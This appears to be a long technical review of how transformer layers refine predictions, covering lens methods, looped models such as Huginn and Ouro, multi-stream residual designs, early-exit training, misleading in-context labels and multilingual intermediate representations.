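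### Why harder problems did not use deeper layers

If models solve problems in serial steps, longer problems might be expected to use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with MQuAKE, a set of questions with a known number of factual steps, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty. For each problem, they repeated their layer-skipping test for later positions. If e_l is the effect of skipping layer l, the depth score is

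d = (sum of l × e_l) / (sum of e_l)

A higher score means the influential layers are deeper in the network. In 20 random examples at each level, the score didn't rise with the number of steps or the difficulty of the problem.

Csordás and colleagues also looked at individual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the vector at one position and layer at a time with an average vector containing no specific information, then measured how much the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, every number remained important until about the middle of the network, and numbers needed for later steps did not stay important longer than the others. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but the second half of the network still had little effect. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't compose intermediate results.

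The measurements don't support a conclusion that strong. The depth score counts only effects on later positions, so it misses a result that the model computes and uses at the same position. In Opus, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared one after another at the last position of the prompt. Replacing vectors at the other positions can miss such steps too. If a model copied all the numbers to the last position by the middle of the network, the vectors at the other positions would all stop mattering at the same time, even if the model then combined the numbers one by one.

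An average can also hide an extra step. Suppose the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model each have an influence of 1 and the rest have 0, which gives a depth score of 20.5. If layer 60 also had an influence of 1 on a harder question, the score would rise only to about 21.5. With 20 varied examples, random variation could easily obscure such a small difference.

A model might also use a fixed sequence of layers for every question. For example, one group of layers could identify people, places and animals, and a later group could look up facts about them. A two-step question would use both groups in order, and a one-step question would use the same layers but need less computation from them. The model would be composing steps, but the depth score wouldn't rise with the number of steps.

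The findings on two-step questions mostly measure different things. The swaps show that some answers depend on an intermediate concept, while the depth score shows that the average depth of the influential layers doesn't increase with the number of steps. Gurnee and colleagues chose questions that their model could nearly always answer, so their results don't show how often composition occurs in ordinary use. The depth score result is still evidence against the idea that a model routinely uses more layers for a longer problem.

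The arithmetic results are harder to reconcile. In Opus, changing an intermediate result still altered the answer almost 80% of the way through the network, whereas in Llama 3.1 8B the numbers in the prompt had little effect after the middle layers. Llama could have gathered the numbers at the last position before combining them, or it could have computed the answer without separate steps. The models may also differ. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps used deeper layers in the few examples they examined. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly did not produce this effect.

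Researchers could separate these possibilities by using both methods on the same model and questions. Neuronpedia already provides Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B. If swapping an intermediate changed the answers to MQuAKE questions while the depth score stayed flat, the score would be failing to detect real composition. If the swaps left the answers unchanged, Llama might be reaching its answers without the intermediate, or the lens might be failing to capture it. To tell which, the researchers would also need to try vectors found without the lens.

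## Which architectures break smooth refinement?

Most of the language models discussed so far have one residual stream, different weights in every layer, and normalization before each sublayer. Other designs can stop refinement, so that later layers no longer improve the answer, or merely hide it, because the answer keeps improving in a format that a particular lens can't decode. Either case can produce a jagged plot of lens readings, so telling them apart requires a second readout or an intervention.

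### When the vector changes size

The residual equation requires h and F(h) to have the same shape. At the start of a new stage, an image network usually halves the height and width of its grid and doubles the number of channels. ResNet-110, for example, goes from 32 × 32 positions with 16 channels to 16 × 16 positions with 32 channels, so 16,384 numbers become 8,192. A downsampling shortcut W makes the old vector fit:

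h_next = W·h + F(h)

The simplest shortcut keeps every second row and column and fills the new channels with zeros. This preserves 4,096 of the old values in their original channels, and F(h) has to carry over any other information worth keeping. A learned shortcut can also mix the channels, so the same direction may represent something different after the shortcut.

The update at such a block must do more than refine, and the format changes, but refinement can continue. Lippl and colleagues still saw the error fall smoothly within every stage when they used the next stage's layers to read the vectors. A lens that used only the final classifier would show nothing in the early stages, because the vectors there are the wrong size for it.

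### Normalization and the growing stream

A transformer can normalize the stream before a sublayer reads it (pre-norm) or after the addition (post-norm):

pre-norm: h_next = h + F(norm(h))

post-norm: h_next = norm(h + F(h))

Suppose the stream starts with length 1, and every update has length 1 and is at right angles to the stream. With post-norm, each layer shrinks the old content by a factor of √2, so after ten layers the starting vector accounts for 3% of the stream's length. With pre-norm, the starting vector keeps its length while the stream grows to √11, so it accounts for 30%.

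With post-norm, the stream is therefore no longer a simple sum of updates. Post-norm usually multiplies each number in the stream by a learned scale after every addition, which gives the stream's format more chances to drift. Pre-norm applies these scales only to the copy each sublayer reads.

A drawback of pre-norm is that the residual stream grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that after L independent updates of length 1, a layer needs an update of length √L to overwrite the stream. An update of length 1 is then only 1/√L as long as the stream. Small late updates are consistent with refinement, but these become relatively smaller because the stream is longer, whether or not the answer is right. A converging method takes smaller steps because less error remains.

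Sun and colleagues named the weak contribution of late layers the curse of depth in 2025. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) attributes it to exponential growth in the residual stream's variance, which pushes deep layers towards passing on their input unchanged. Steady exponential growth can't do this by itself, because the stream can grow by a fixed percentage per layer only if the updates grow just as fast. Gradual growth also doesn't explain why the relative size of the updates fell so sharply halfway through Llama 3.1 70B. If the updates were independent and equal in size, their relative size would fall only from 0.158 to 0.156 between layers 40 and 41.

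One proposed remedy, LayerNorm scaling, divides the normalized input of layer l by √l:

LN_l(x) = LayerNorm(x) / √l

*IMU-1* (2026), which describes a recipe for training small language models, uses this scaling to give deep layers a proportional impact. But if each sublayer's output shrinks along with its input, the scaling makes deep updates smaller relative to the stream. The updates have lengths of 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on. The stream grows more slowly, but the 64th update is only about 6% of its length, compared with 13% without scaling. Any benefit therefore has to come from how training responds to the scaling.

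*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm scaling didn't improve the use of depth on any of three measures in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their depth more, with or without the scaling.

A designer can also scale the update itself:

h_next = h + α·F(h)

With α fixed at 1/L, the random parts of the updates fade in very deep networks, as in Chizat's analysis. ReZero instead learns α, starting from zero. An untrained ReZero network passes its input through unchanged, so all its layers begin with the same format, although training can change that. DeepNorm keeps post-norm but multiplies h by a constant greater than 1 before adding the update. With a constant of 3, the starting vector in the example above would account for 59% of the stream's length after ten layers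 instead of 3%.

Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, let a model set the strength of each update separately for each token. This lowered perplexity by 2.5% compared with ordinary residual connections, so the best update strength seems to depend on the token as well as the layer.

Layers some distance apart can still share much of their format, whatever happens to the size of the updates. In *Write Back the Δ*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) took the total update Gemma 3 4B made to the residual stream between layers 9 and 18, and added a small amount of it back at layer 9 on another pass. Perplexity fell by 7.8%, and similar changes lowered it by 5–6% in three other models. Adding back the whole vector from layer 18, rather than the difference, helped less, and adding back the vector from layer 9 didn't help at all.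 The earlier layers could evidently use an update from later ones. The improvement also shows that the models' predictions had not converged after a single pass.

### Huginn's four repeated blocks

Looped language models repeat the same layers for each token, much like the image networks with shared weights. Huginn-3.5B has eight transformer blocks. The first two process the input, and the next four, R1 to R4, repeat as many times as the user chooses. The repeated blocks start from a random vector and receive the first two blocks' output again at the start of every loop. The last two blocks turn the result into a prediction. With 16 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks.

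Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn 100 small arithmetic problems, such as (9 + 8) * 2, and told it to answer without writing out any steps. They tracked the rank of its final answer from block to block. The rank didn't improve smoothly. With the logit lens, it swung widely within every loop and was far worse after R4 than after most other blocks.

They then tried a coda lens, which runs the vector through the two closing blocks before the unembedding. With this lens, R4 was the most readable block. In one example, the logit lens turned R4's vector into words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave "6" and "5". For R1, the logit lens instead gave digits, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".

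Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because its output has to work as input to both R1 and the closing blocks. The coda lens shows that an unreadable vector can contain useful information about the answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer was complete after R4, because the closing blocks might do some of the arithmetic.

A network can oscillate within each loop and still converge. Suppose blocks R1 to R4 add 2, 1, 0 and −3 to the answer's score. The score rises and falls within every loop, but it is the same at any given block from one loop to the next. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found this kind of cycle in Huginn. If running R1, R2, R3 and R4 in order returns a vector to where it started, then running R2, R3, R4 and R1 does the same for the vector that R1 outputs. Each block therefore has its own fixed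 point, and the stream cycles through the four.

On 256 GSM8K problems, the distance between each layer's vector and its value at loop 128 shrank quickly in the looped models Huginn and Parcae, and in a Llama model that researchers had converted into a looped model. It didn't in Ouro 1.4B, whose vectors kept drifting.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, the logit lens gave the model's next word the most probability after the last of the four blocks, but Lu and colleagues found the lens least useful there. The results may differ because the first study used whole chat replies, while Lu and colleagues used the last position of arithmetic prompts.

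Extra loops improved Huginn's accuracy on math problems only slightly. Without written reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.11% with 4 loops to 4.93% with 32, or from 41 to 65 correct answers out of 1,319. It then stayed between 4.6% and 5% up to 256 loops. With written reasoning, accuracy reached 24.87% under strict scoring. The plateau is consistent with the model's state having settled, though its answers to most of the problems were wrong.

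Lu and colleagues also looked for serial steps in 67 short problems that Huginn solved correctly. In 2 * 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result 6 should rise in the rankings before the answer, 7. They found no such order, and both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops. Their comparison word was "the", but an unrelated digit would have been a better control, since a general preference for digits would raise both numbers together. They don't rule out steps that their lenses can't detect.

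### Reading newer models once per loop

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) took readings from eight looped models at the end of every loop, which avoids comparing different blocks. They counted a token's state as settled if its late steps were less than a quarter as long as its early ones. They also measured how well each loop's reading predicted the next token of the prompt. The table covers seven of the eight models.

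| Model | Receives the input again in every loop | Tokens whose state settles | Accuracy from loop to loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | yes | 98–100% | rises from 45% to 62%, mostly by loops 8–10 |
| Parcae, Rec-OLMo | yes | 98–100% | gains 2–4 points early, then stays flat |
| LoopUS | no | 98–100% | rises from 24% to 42% in one step, then stays flat |
| Ouro 2.6B | no | 93–96% | best at loop 4 |
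| Ouro 1.4B | no | 10–19% | best at loop 3 or 4, then falls |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | no | 40–62% | usually best at loop 1 or 2 |

States settle in most of these models, but the test for settling is lenient. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would pass after a few loops, even though their sum grows without limit. The much longer runs by Blayney and colleagues are better evidence that Huginn and Parcae converge.

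It is also hard to tell from a settled state how much the loops improved the answer. In the Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo models, 76–89% of generated tokens were already ranked first after one loop and stayed there. Only Huginn reached its answers gradually. It had settled on 33% of its tokens after the first loop and didn't reach 90% until loops 8 to 11. Of these models, Huginn looks most like a network that refines a guess, although its oscillation within each loop makes this hard to see.

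The candidates' scores can keep changing after the answer has stopped changing. If two candidates score 5 and 1 and later score 9 and 7, the first still wins, but its lead has halved. Luo and Yu (2026) examined such changes in Huginn and Ouro in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. Large changes often didn't affect the answer because they raised all the candidates' scores together, widened the winner's lead, or favoured a candidate too far behind to win.

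### What makes a loop settle

Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of architecture, separately from training, in 12-layer looped models with random weights. None of the models settled unless they received the input again at every loop, and most settled when they did, although Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps remained unstable. One pre-norm model without repeated input appeared to settle when they measured only the direction of its residual stream, but this was because the stream was growing without limit.

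They then trained small versions of Parcae in which they could control how much of the old state each loop kept:

h_next = ρ·h + B·e + R(h, e)

Here e is the input that every loop receives, B is a learned matrix, and R contains the nonlinear part. The researchers trained the models with at most 16 loops and later ran them for up to 128. With ρ = 1, which keeps the whole old state as an ordinary residual connection does, the stream kept growing, and perplexity rose when the models ran for more loops than in training. With ρ = 0.25, both the stream and perplexity remained stable.

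If the other two terms add a total of 1 at each step, h grows without limit when ρ = 1 but settles at about 1.33 when ρ = 0.25. Keeping all of h at each update makes a network additive, but it also makes convergence harder, because nothing in h fades unless a later update removes it.

A loop that discards old content quickly can recover from damage. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a test that replaced Huginn's repeated input with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. The model switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the replacement began at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one ranked near the top within about four. Refinement, unlike averaging, predicts this response to error. The result also means that Huginn keeps recomputing its answer from the input, since its state retains little from more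 than two loops earlier.

Noise tests by Olszowiec and colleagues fit this result. Noise fifty times as long as the starting vector barely affected the models that receive the input again, while noise four times as long made the other models produce broken or unrelated text. These tests are less informative, though, because the first group starts from random vectors anyway and the noise left their repeated input intact.

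Whether a looped model converges depends on its training as well as its architecture. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Huginn-style models with five loops and varied how many of those loops gradients passed through. When gradients passed through all five, running the model for 64 loops raised its perplexity by more than 25%. When they passed through only the last two, perplexity rose by at most 2%. We therefore can't tell from comparing released models such as Huginn and Ouro how much of the difference comes from their architecture. In the controlled comparisons of *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026), the full Huginn design scored higher than Ouro's on all ten benchmarks, but higher scores don't show that its answers converge.

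### Several residual streams instead of one

Hyper-connections replace the residual stream with several parallel streams. Let the rows of x be the streams for one token. A sublayer F then updates them as follows:

x_next = H_res·x + H_postᵀ·F(H_pre·x)

H_pre sets how much the sublayer reads from each stream, H_post sets how much of its output goes to each, and H_res mixes the existing streams. Suppose two streams hold 4 and 0. If the sublayer reads half of each, it receives 2, and suppose it outputs 1. If H_res exchanges 10% of each stream's content, the streams become 3.6 and 0.4. Adding the output to the first stream with a weight of 2 gives 5.6 and 0.4.

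A constrained variant called mHC requires the entries of H_res to be zero or positive and every row and column to sum to 1. This limits how much repeated mixing can amplify the streams, and it keeps their average the same. The average then changes only through the sublayer's output:

average_next = average + v·F(H_pre·x)

Here v is the average writing weight, which is 1 in the example, so the average rises from 2 to 3. The equation resembles the ordinary residual one, but the average alone no longer determines the next update. Streams of 4 and 0 have the same average as streams of 2 and 2, yet a sublayer that reads only the first stream receives 4 in one case and 2 in the other. A lens applied to the average can miss this difference, and applying it to a single stream instead can miss what the others hold.

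If H_res doesn't mix the streams at all, joining them end to end gives an ordinary residual network with a longer vector. Trained models often come close to this. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that the streams often mixed little after an early stage, and that one stream held most of the signal and interpretable features. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) also reports almost no mixing.

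Other models use their streams more evenly. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) found little mixing but only limited evidence of a dominant stream. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) found, by removing and restoring streams, that some duplicated each other and others complemented each other. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that when the streams of text-retrieval models had different training goals, they diverged mainly in the final layers.

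Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues reported the clearest division of labour between streams in their October 2026 analysis of diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in parallel. In a 16-block model with two streams, one stream kept an early version of each position's vector while the other accumulated evidence about the missing words. Using two streams lowered perplexity by 5.7% compared with an ordinary residual connection, and adding a third or fourth lowered it little further.

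Through the middle of the network, layers did only 6% of their reading from the preserved stream and 3% of their writing to it. Near the end of this stretch, replacing the stream with its version from the first block raised the loss by at most 0.006. Late layers started to read from it again.

To trace how information from one word reaches another, researchers masked a visible word that helped the model predict a missing one. They then restored the original vector in the residual stream at the missing word's position. Restoring it early in the network undid only 5.9% of the damage to the prediction. By the ninth block, restoring it undid 88.9%, so most of the useful information from the visible word had reached that position. The experiment shows that evidence accumulates, but it doesn't show whether later layers correct errors in an earlier guess.

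A lens on the preserved stream would probably show almost no progress through the middle layers, even while evidence accumulated in the other stream. The same broad pattern appeared in a separate billion-parameter model, although the streams' roles were reversed. In a comparable two-stream model that predicts text from left to right, layers kept reading both streams throughout, so having two streams doesn't always produce this division.

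A designer can also assign the roles in advance. Tiny Recursive Models keep one stream for the answer and another for intermediate work, and update the working stream several times before each update of the answer. Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026), in *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, adapted this design to left-to-right prediction and found no reliable benefit. On addition, the adapted model got 12% of characters right, compared with 80% for an ordinary transformer with the same computation. Simpler two-stream models did well, so the nested updates seem to have hurt performance more than the separate answer stream did.

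### Refinement that stops and refinement that hides

Ouro has both problems. It repeats its entire stack of layers, and its training scores the prediction after every loop (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026, *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*). The output at the end of each loop therefore has to be in a format that the unembedding can read, but the outputs of the layers in between don't have to be.

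*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that in the middle of a loop in Ouro 2.6B, the logit lens's top word matched the model's next word at only 1–7% of positions, compared with 64–71% at the ends of loops. Over the first three loop ends, the divergence from the final output fell from 1.7 to 0.5 to 0.1 nats. The prediction therefore approached its final form from loop to loop, even though most of the layers in between looked unreadable through the logit lens. Blayney and colleagues found the same pattern in Ouro 1.4B, where early layers in each later loop moved the vector out of the next-word format and later layers moved it back.

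The improvement stops beyond the trained number of loops. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro 1.4B for six loops instead of four, its accuracy on prompt tokens fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. A mismatched lens is unlikely to explain the drop, because they read the model's predictions at the ends of loops, where training had made them readable.

The version of Ouro 1.4B trained for written reasoning got worse with later loops, even within the number used in training. Those loops turned initially correct predictions into wrong ones for 9.1% of tokens and corrected wrong ones for 7.0%. However, this test measures how well a model predicts its prompt, so later loops might still help it solve a problem.

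A lens can also create the appearance of refinement. Concepts in Huginn seemed to build up from loop to loop when only four of the loop ends had Jacobian lenses. Each lens worked only for vectors within about two loops of its target, so part of the trend came from some vectors being farther than others from their lens's target. With a lens for every loop end, the number of readable concepts levelled off after the first few loops and stayed roughly constant until the closing blocks.

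Two training runs with the same architecture and task can produce different logit-lens readings. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies small looped models that follow a chain of links from one item to the next. In one run of a two-layer model looped 16 times, the logit lens showed the second item, then the third, then the answer, with peak probabilities of 0.53, 0.93 and 1.00. In another run of the same design with a different random seed, the second and third items never appeared alone. At loop 13, those two items and the answer each had a probability of 0.28, and the answer reached 0.91 only after the last loop.

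## Which training objectives and kinds of data break it?

Two training runs of the same looped design gave different lens readings, so architecture alone doesn't determine what the lens shows at a middle layer. The training objective and the input matter too. When readings jump around or get worse, the later layers may have spoiled the answer or revised it because new information arrived, or the lens may have misread a format it doesn't fit.

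### Scoring the middle layers during training

Ordinary next-word training scores only the last layer, so it rates two three-layer networks equally if the losses after each layer are 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8 in one and 1.9, 2.4 and 0.8 in the other. An early-exit loss also scores the middle layers:

total loss = w_1 · loss(h_1) + w_2 · loss(h_2) + … + w_L · loss(h_L)

The weights w add up to 1. If they are equal, the first network's total is 1.2 and the second's is 1.7, so training favours the network that improves at every layer. Developers use such losses to build models that can stop at a middle layer and save computation.

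In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) continued training several Llama models with an early-exit loss. They used one unembedding for all layers, which also pushes the layers towards a shared format. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the exit after layer 16 had about a fifth of the last layer's weight in the loss, and each exit was used in only one training step out of eight. They also skipped layers at random during training, later ones more often. They tested the middle and last layers on Wikipedia text and on MMLU, an exam with four options per question.

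| Model | Training | Wikipedia perplexity, middle / last layer | MMLU accuracy, middle / last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | original | 1,900 / 4.32 | 38.9% / 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | with early exits | 8.12 / 4.30 | 40.2% / 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | original | 507 / 3.97 | 49.2% / 55.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | with early exits | 10.5 / 3.98 | 52.9% / 53.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | original | 110,000 / 5.63 | 27.6% / 66.5% |
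| Llama 3 8B | with early exits | 12.2 / 5.38 | 38.1% / 60.5% |

The early-exit loss made the middle layers readable and barely raised the last layer's perplexity. The original middle layers may have held much of the same information in a format the unembedding couldn't decode, so the fall in their perplexity from 1,900 to 8 doesn't mean the guess improved that much. After the extra training, though, the same unembedding works at both depths, and the later layers still halve the perplexity. This is good evidence that the network refines its guess in a shared format, as the early-exit loss trained it to do.

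Llama 3 8B lost six points on MMLU at the last layer. The comparison is with the original model, so some of the loss may come from the new training data. The original Llama 3 was also much harder to read at its middle layers than Llama 2. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that this is due to its longer training, and one of their experiments supports this. If so, more next-word training can make middle layers less readable while the model improves.

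Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, found a similar trend, in which newer models could usually skip fewer layers. They tested each model with an ideal stopping rule, which was given the final output in advance and stopped once a middle layer's scores closely matched it. On MMLU, with accuracy falling by at most five percentage points, the rule skipped 4.7% of layers in Llama 2 7B but only 0.2% in Llama 3 8B and 0.1% in Qwen 3 8B. OpenAI's newer GPT-OSS 20B was an exception, at 7.3%. Because the rule applies the unembedding directly to middle layers, a low figure may reflect a change of format between layers rather than a lack of refinement.

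Randomly skipping layers during training can be enough to improve early exits. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) reports that a model trained without skipping got noticeably worse when it stopped one layer early, while models trained with skipping had a lower loss at every exit. This is probably because, when training skips the last few layers, the unembedding receives an earlier layer's vector, so the ordinary loss acts as an early-exit loss for that step.

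A stricter method trains parts of the network separately. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split 24-layer language models into two or four modules and trained each module on its own prediction of the next word, with no gradient passing from later modules to earlier ones. Training therefore rewarded an early module for computing "spider" as a step toward "eight" only if "spider" also improved that module's own prediction.

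A 1.3-billion-parameter model with four modules reached a perplexity of 23.6, compared with 21.6 under ordinary training, and averaged 45.0% on six tests, compared with 45.9%. At this scale, requiring a guess from every module worsened results only slightly. The model could still have used serial composition, because each module had six layers in which to compute intermediate steps.

The early modules' predictions matched the model's final prediction 71–75% of the time, compared with 16–51% for the middle layers of the ordinary model. This comparison favours the modules, because each early module had its own trained head between its vector and the unembedding.

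Yin and colleagues also tested how much a shared format helps. In a small model, they gave each module a differently rotated copy of the same unembedding. Every head could still produce the same predictions, but perplexity rose by up to 13.3. Residual connections carry one module's format into the next, so each later module had to translate it. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a residual network can rotate its vector at every layer, but doing so made training less effective in this experiment.

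### Masked words and tables

Some language models are trained to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. The model has to build up a guess at each masked position, but the visible words are already given and training doesn't require the model to predict them, so there may be no guess to refine there. If a lens shows no progress at visible positions, that doesn't mean refinement has failed.

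Diffusion language models are usually designed to refine a text over several passes, but this doesn't show that their layers refine a guess within each pass. Alimaskina and colleagues replaced each token's own update strengths in their two-stream model with averages, one block at a time. This did the most damage in early blocks for visible tokens and in late blocks for masked tokens. The early layers seem to prepare the visible tokens as evidence, and the late layers to do more of the predicting.

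Tabular models are a clearer case of refinement. They receive a table with labels on some rows and predict the missing labels in one pass. Rezaei Balef and colleagues studied six such models on 49 small classification tasks. Because the set of classes was fixed, they could measure progress without a lens. In all six models, vectors from different classes generally moved farther apart with depth, though one model made a visible jump at its fifth layer.

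The models' own final decoder hid much of this progress. It did badly on vectors from early layers and then improved suddenly, while decoders retrained for each layer did well from early on. A retrained decoder might do some of the later layers' work, but measuring the growing distance between classes doesn't require a decoder. The original decoder's sudden improvement was therefore at least partly due to its inability to read the earlier vectors.

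Skipping a middle or late layer did little harm. Performance measured at the layers after the skipped one dipped and then recovered, except when the researchers skipped the first layer. Repeating a layer slightly improved two of the models, as expected if layers refine the answer. Swapping layers did more harm than it does in language models. This is evidence against simple averaging, because independent contributions should work in any order.

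Rezaei Balef and colleagues then trained three small tabular models: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that repeated a single layer up to six times. The repeated-layer model had 20% of the six-layer model's parameters and performed almost as well, while the single-layer model did clearly worse. The task needs several steps, but as with the repeated block in vision transformers, they can all use the same weights. The six-layer model may still have learned six different steps.

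### What post-training changes

After next-word training, developers usually train a language model further, for example on instructions or long written reasoning. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* tests whether this further training changes how the model uses its layers by comparing Qwen 2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. It defines effective depth as the layer where updates switch from opposing the residual stream to strengthening it.

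On GSM8K problems, the switch came at layer 46 of 64 in the ordinary and instruction-trained 32B models, and at layer 42 in the reasoning version. In the corresponding 14B models, it came at layers 30, 32 and 30 of 48. Training on long reasoning didn't push the switch deeper. The study concludes that the reasoning models reason better because they write more steps, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

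Measures based on the logit lens mostly agreed, but they were unstable. For the 1.5B reasoning model, one of them gave an effective depth of 20 layers on a test of everyday language, 24 on competition mathematics, and 1 on GSM8K.

Wei and colleagues report that post-training tends to make a model less suitable for early exit. This is compatible with the finding that updates still change direction at the same depth, because a middle layer's reading can move away from the final output without changing that depth. Neither finding shows that refinement breaks down. Which tokens the loss covers may also matter. When Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on arithmetic, the number of layers they used depended on whether the loss covered the question as well as the answer.

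### Misleading examples in the prompt

As the tuned-lens results showed, wrong examples in a prompt can make a model's later layers less accurate than its earlier ones. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification tasks with worked examples in the prompt. In some prompts, they consistently swapped the labels, for instance by calling every positive review negative. They then used the logit lens to read the model's answer to a new item at each layer.

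In early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. The two accuracy curves then separated abruptly, rising with correct examples and falling with wrong ones. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all datasets. The same thing happened in all 11 models tested, including versions trained to follow instructions.

The researchers then removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16 and measured its average accuracy on 14 datasets.

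| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy with swapped labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| all layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| feed-forward sublayers only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

With swapped labels, removing only the attention heads from the late layers helped almost as much as removing those layers entirely. The late feed-forward sublayers still ran, and the model still produced its answer at the last layer, so a misfitting lens can't explain the result. Some of the late heads copy labels from similar examples earlier in the prompt. Removing just five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and wrong examples.

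The late layers therefore revised the answer in response to new information. Whether refinement failed depends on whether the answer is judged against the truth or against the training objective. The answer became less accurate, but the later layers may have improved it as a prediction of the text, which is what next-word training rewards. After a series of swapped labels, the most likely next label is another swapped one, and the models' errors followed that pattern. On tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 wrong examples as it did without any.

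A later study, *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), uses this effect as a safeguard. When the context was harmful, stopping early gave better answers than the full model on most of the study's datasets, across a broad range of stopping thresholds.

### English in the middle of other languages

When Llama 2 translates from French to Chinese, the logit lens shows the English word before the Chinese one. *Do Llamas Work in English?* describes three phases in the 80-layer version. Up to layer 40, the lens spreads its probability over almost the whole vocabulary. The English word leads from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word leads in the last ten layers.

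The study gives reason to doubt that the model composes serially, by first writing an English answer and then translating it. The vector's alignment with the unembedding's word directions stayed low throughout the English phase and rose only when Chinese replaced English, so most of the vector was doing something other than scoring words. The study proposes that the middle layers represent a concept common to all languages, which lies closer to English words because about 90% of the training text was English.

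Different probes assign different languages to the same vectors. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared three probes on models with varying amounts of multilingual training. In the later layers, the logit lens gave much more weight to English, while the tuned lens gave more weight to the languages of the task. The third probe, which compares a vector with typical vectors from text in each language and doesn't use the unembedding, also gave English less weight than the logit lens did.

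The tuned lens can't show whether a model passes through English, because its training on final outputs would hide an English intermediate step. *Do Llamas Work in English?* avoided it for this reason. The third probe can mislead too, since a vector may resemble Turkish text simply because the prompt is in Turkish. English was less prominent in more multilingual models such as Aya-23 and Apertus, so the English phase isn't a general feature of language models.

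In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested the order of events with an intervention. They took a sentence that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. One layer at a time, they copied the vector at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing one. For comparison, they also copied vectors from prompts with different sentences.

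Around layer 16 of 34, the copied vector began to switch the output to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence did this just as well, so at that depth the vector carried a choice of language but nothing specific to the sentence. Specific content appeared one layer later. In a reading-comprehension test, copying the vector from a successful version of the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while vectors from other questions left accuracy near chance. Copying switched the output to particular languages other than English only from around layer 24. In two other models, these effects appeared in the same order but at different depths.

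If the model first wrote an English answer and then translated it, the switch to English should arrive together with the content. Here the two arrived separately, which counts against an English draft. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiment covers only the last position, and the prompts that supplied the English vectors explicitly asked for English. The model seems to settle the language late while it processes the content in a format largely shared across languages. A reading can then change from "flower" to its Chinese equivalent because of a late choice of language and a poor readout, even if later layers aren't correcting a wrong answer.

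Reasoning models show a similar pattern. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracked the rank of the correct answer to mathematics problems in several languages and found that it changed across the layers in broadly the same way in each language. In a 32B model, the vectors for widely used languages were also closer to the English vectors than those for rarer languages were.

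### Image tokens

Many models that describe images combine an image encoder with an ordinary language model. A small network, the projector, turns each patch of the image into a vector that enters the language model as if it were a word. Training scores only the words of the caption, so the model isn't trained to predict the next word at image positions. Even a perfect logit lens wouldn't find a draft answer there, although it might find a word for what the patch shows.

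In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 judge whether any of a lens's top five words for an image token matched its patch or the rest of the image. Across 15 models, the logit lens produced a match for only 24% of image tokens. In every model the team trained themselves, it did so for less than a quarter of tokens in the early layers, though the rate was usually much higher near the end.

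Their own method compares the image vector with vectors that the same language model produced while reading millions of image captions, and returns the words whose vectors are most similar. It passed for 68% of image tokens, and for a majority in every layer. Part of this lead may come from using captions, which consist largely of words for visible things. Even a poorly chosen caption word therefore has a fair chance of matching something in the image, whereas the logit lens can return any token in the vocabulary.

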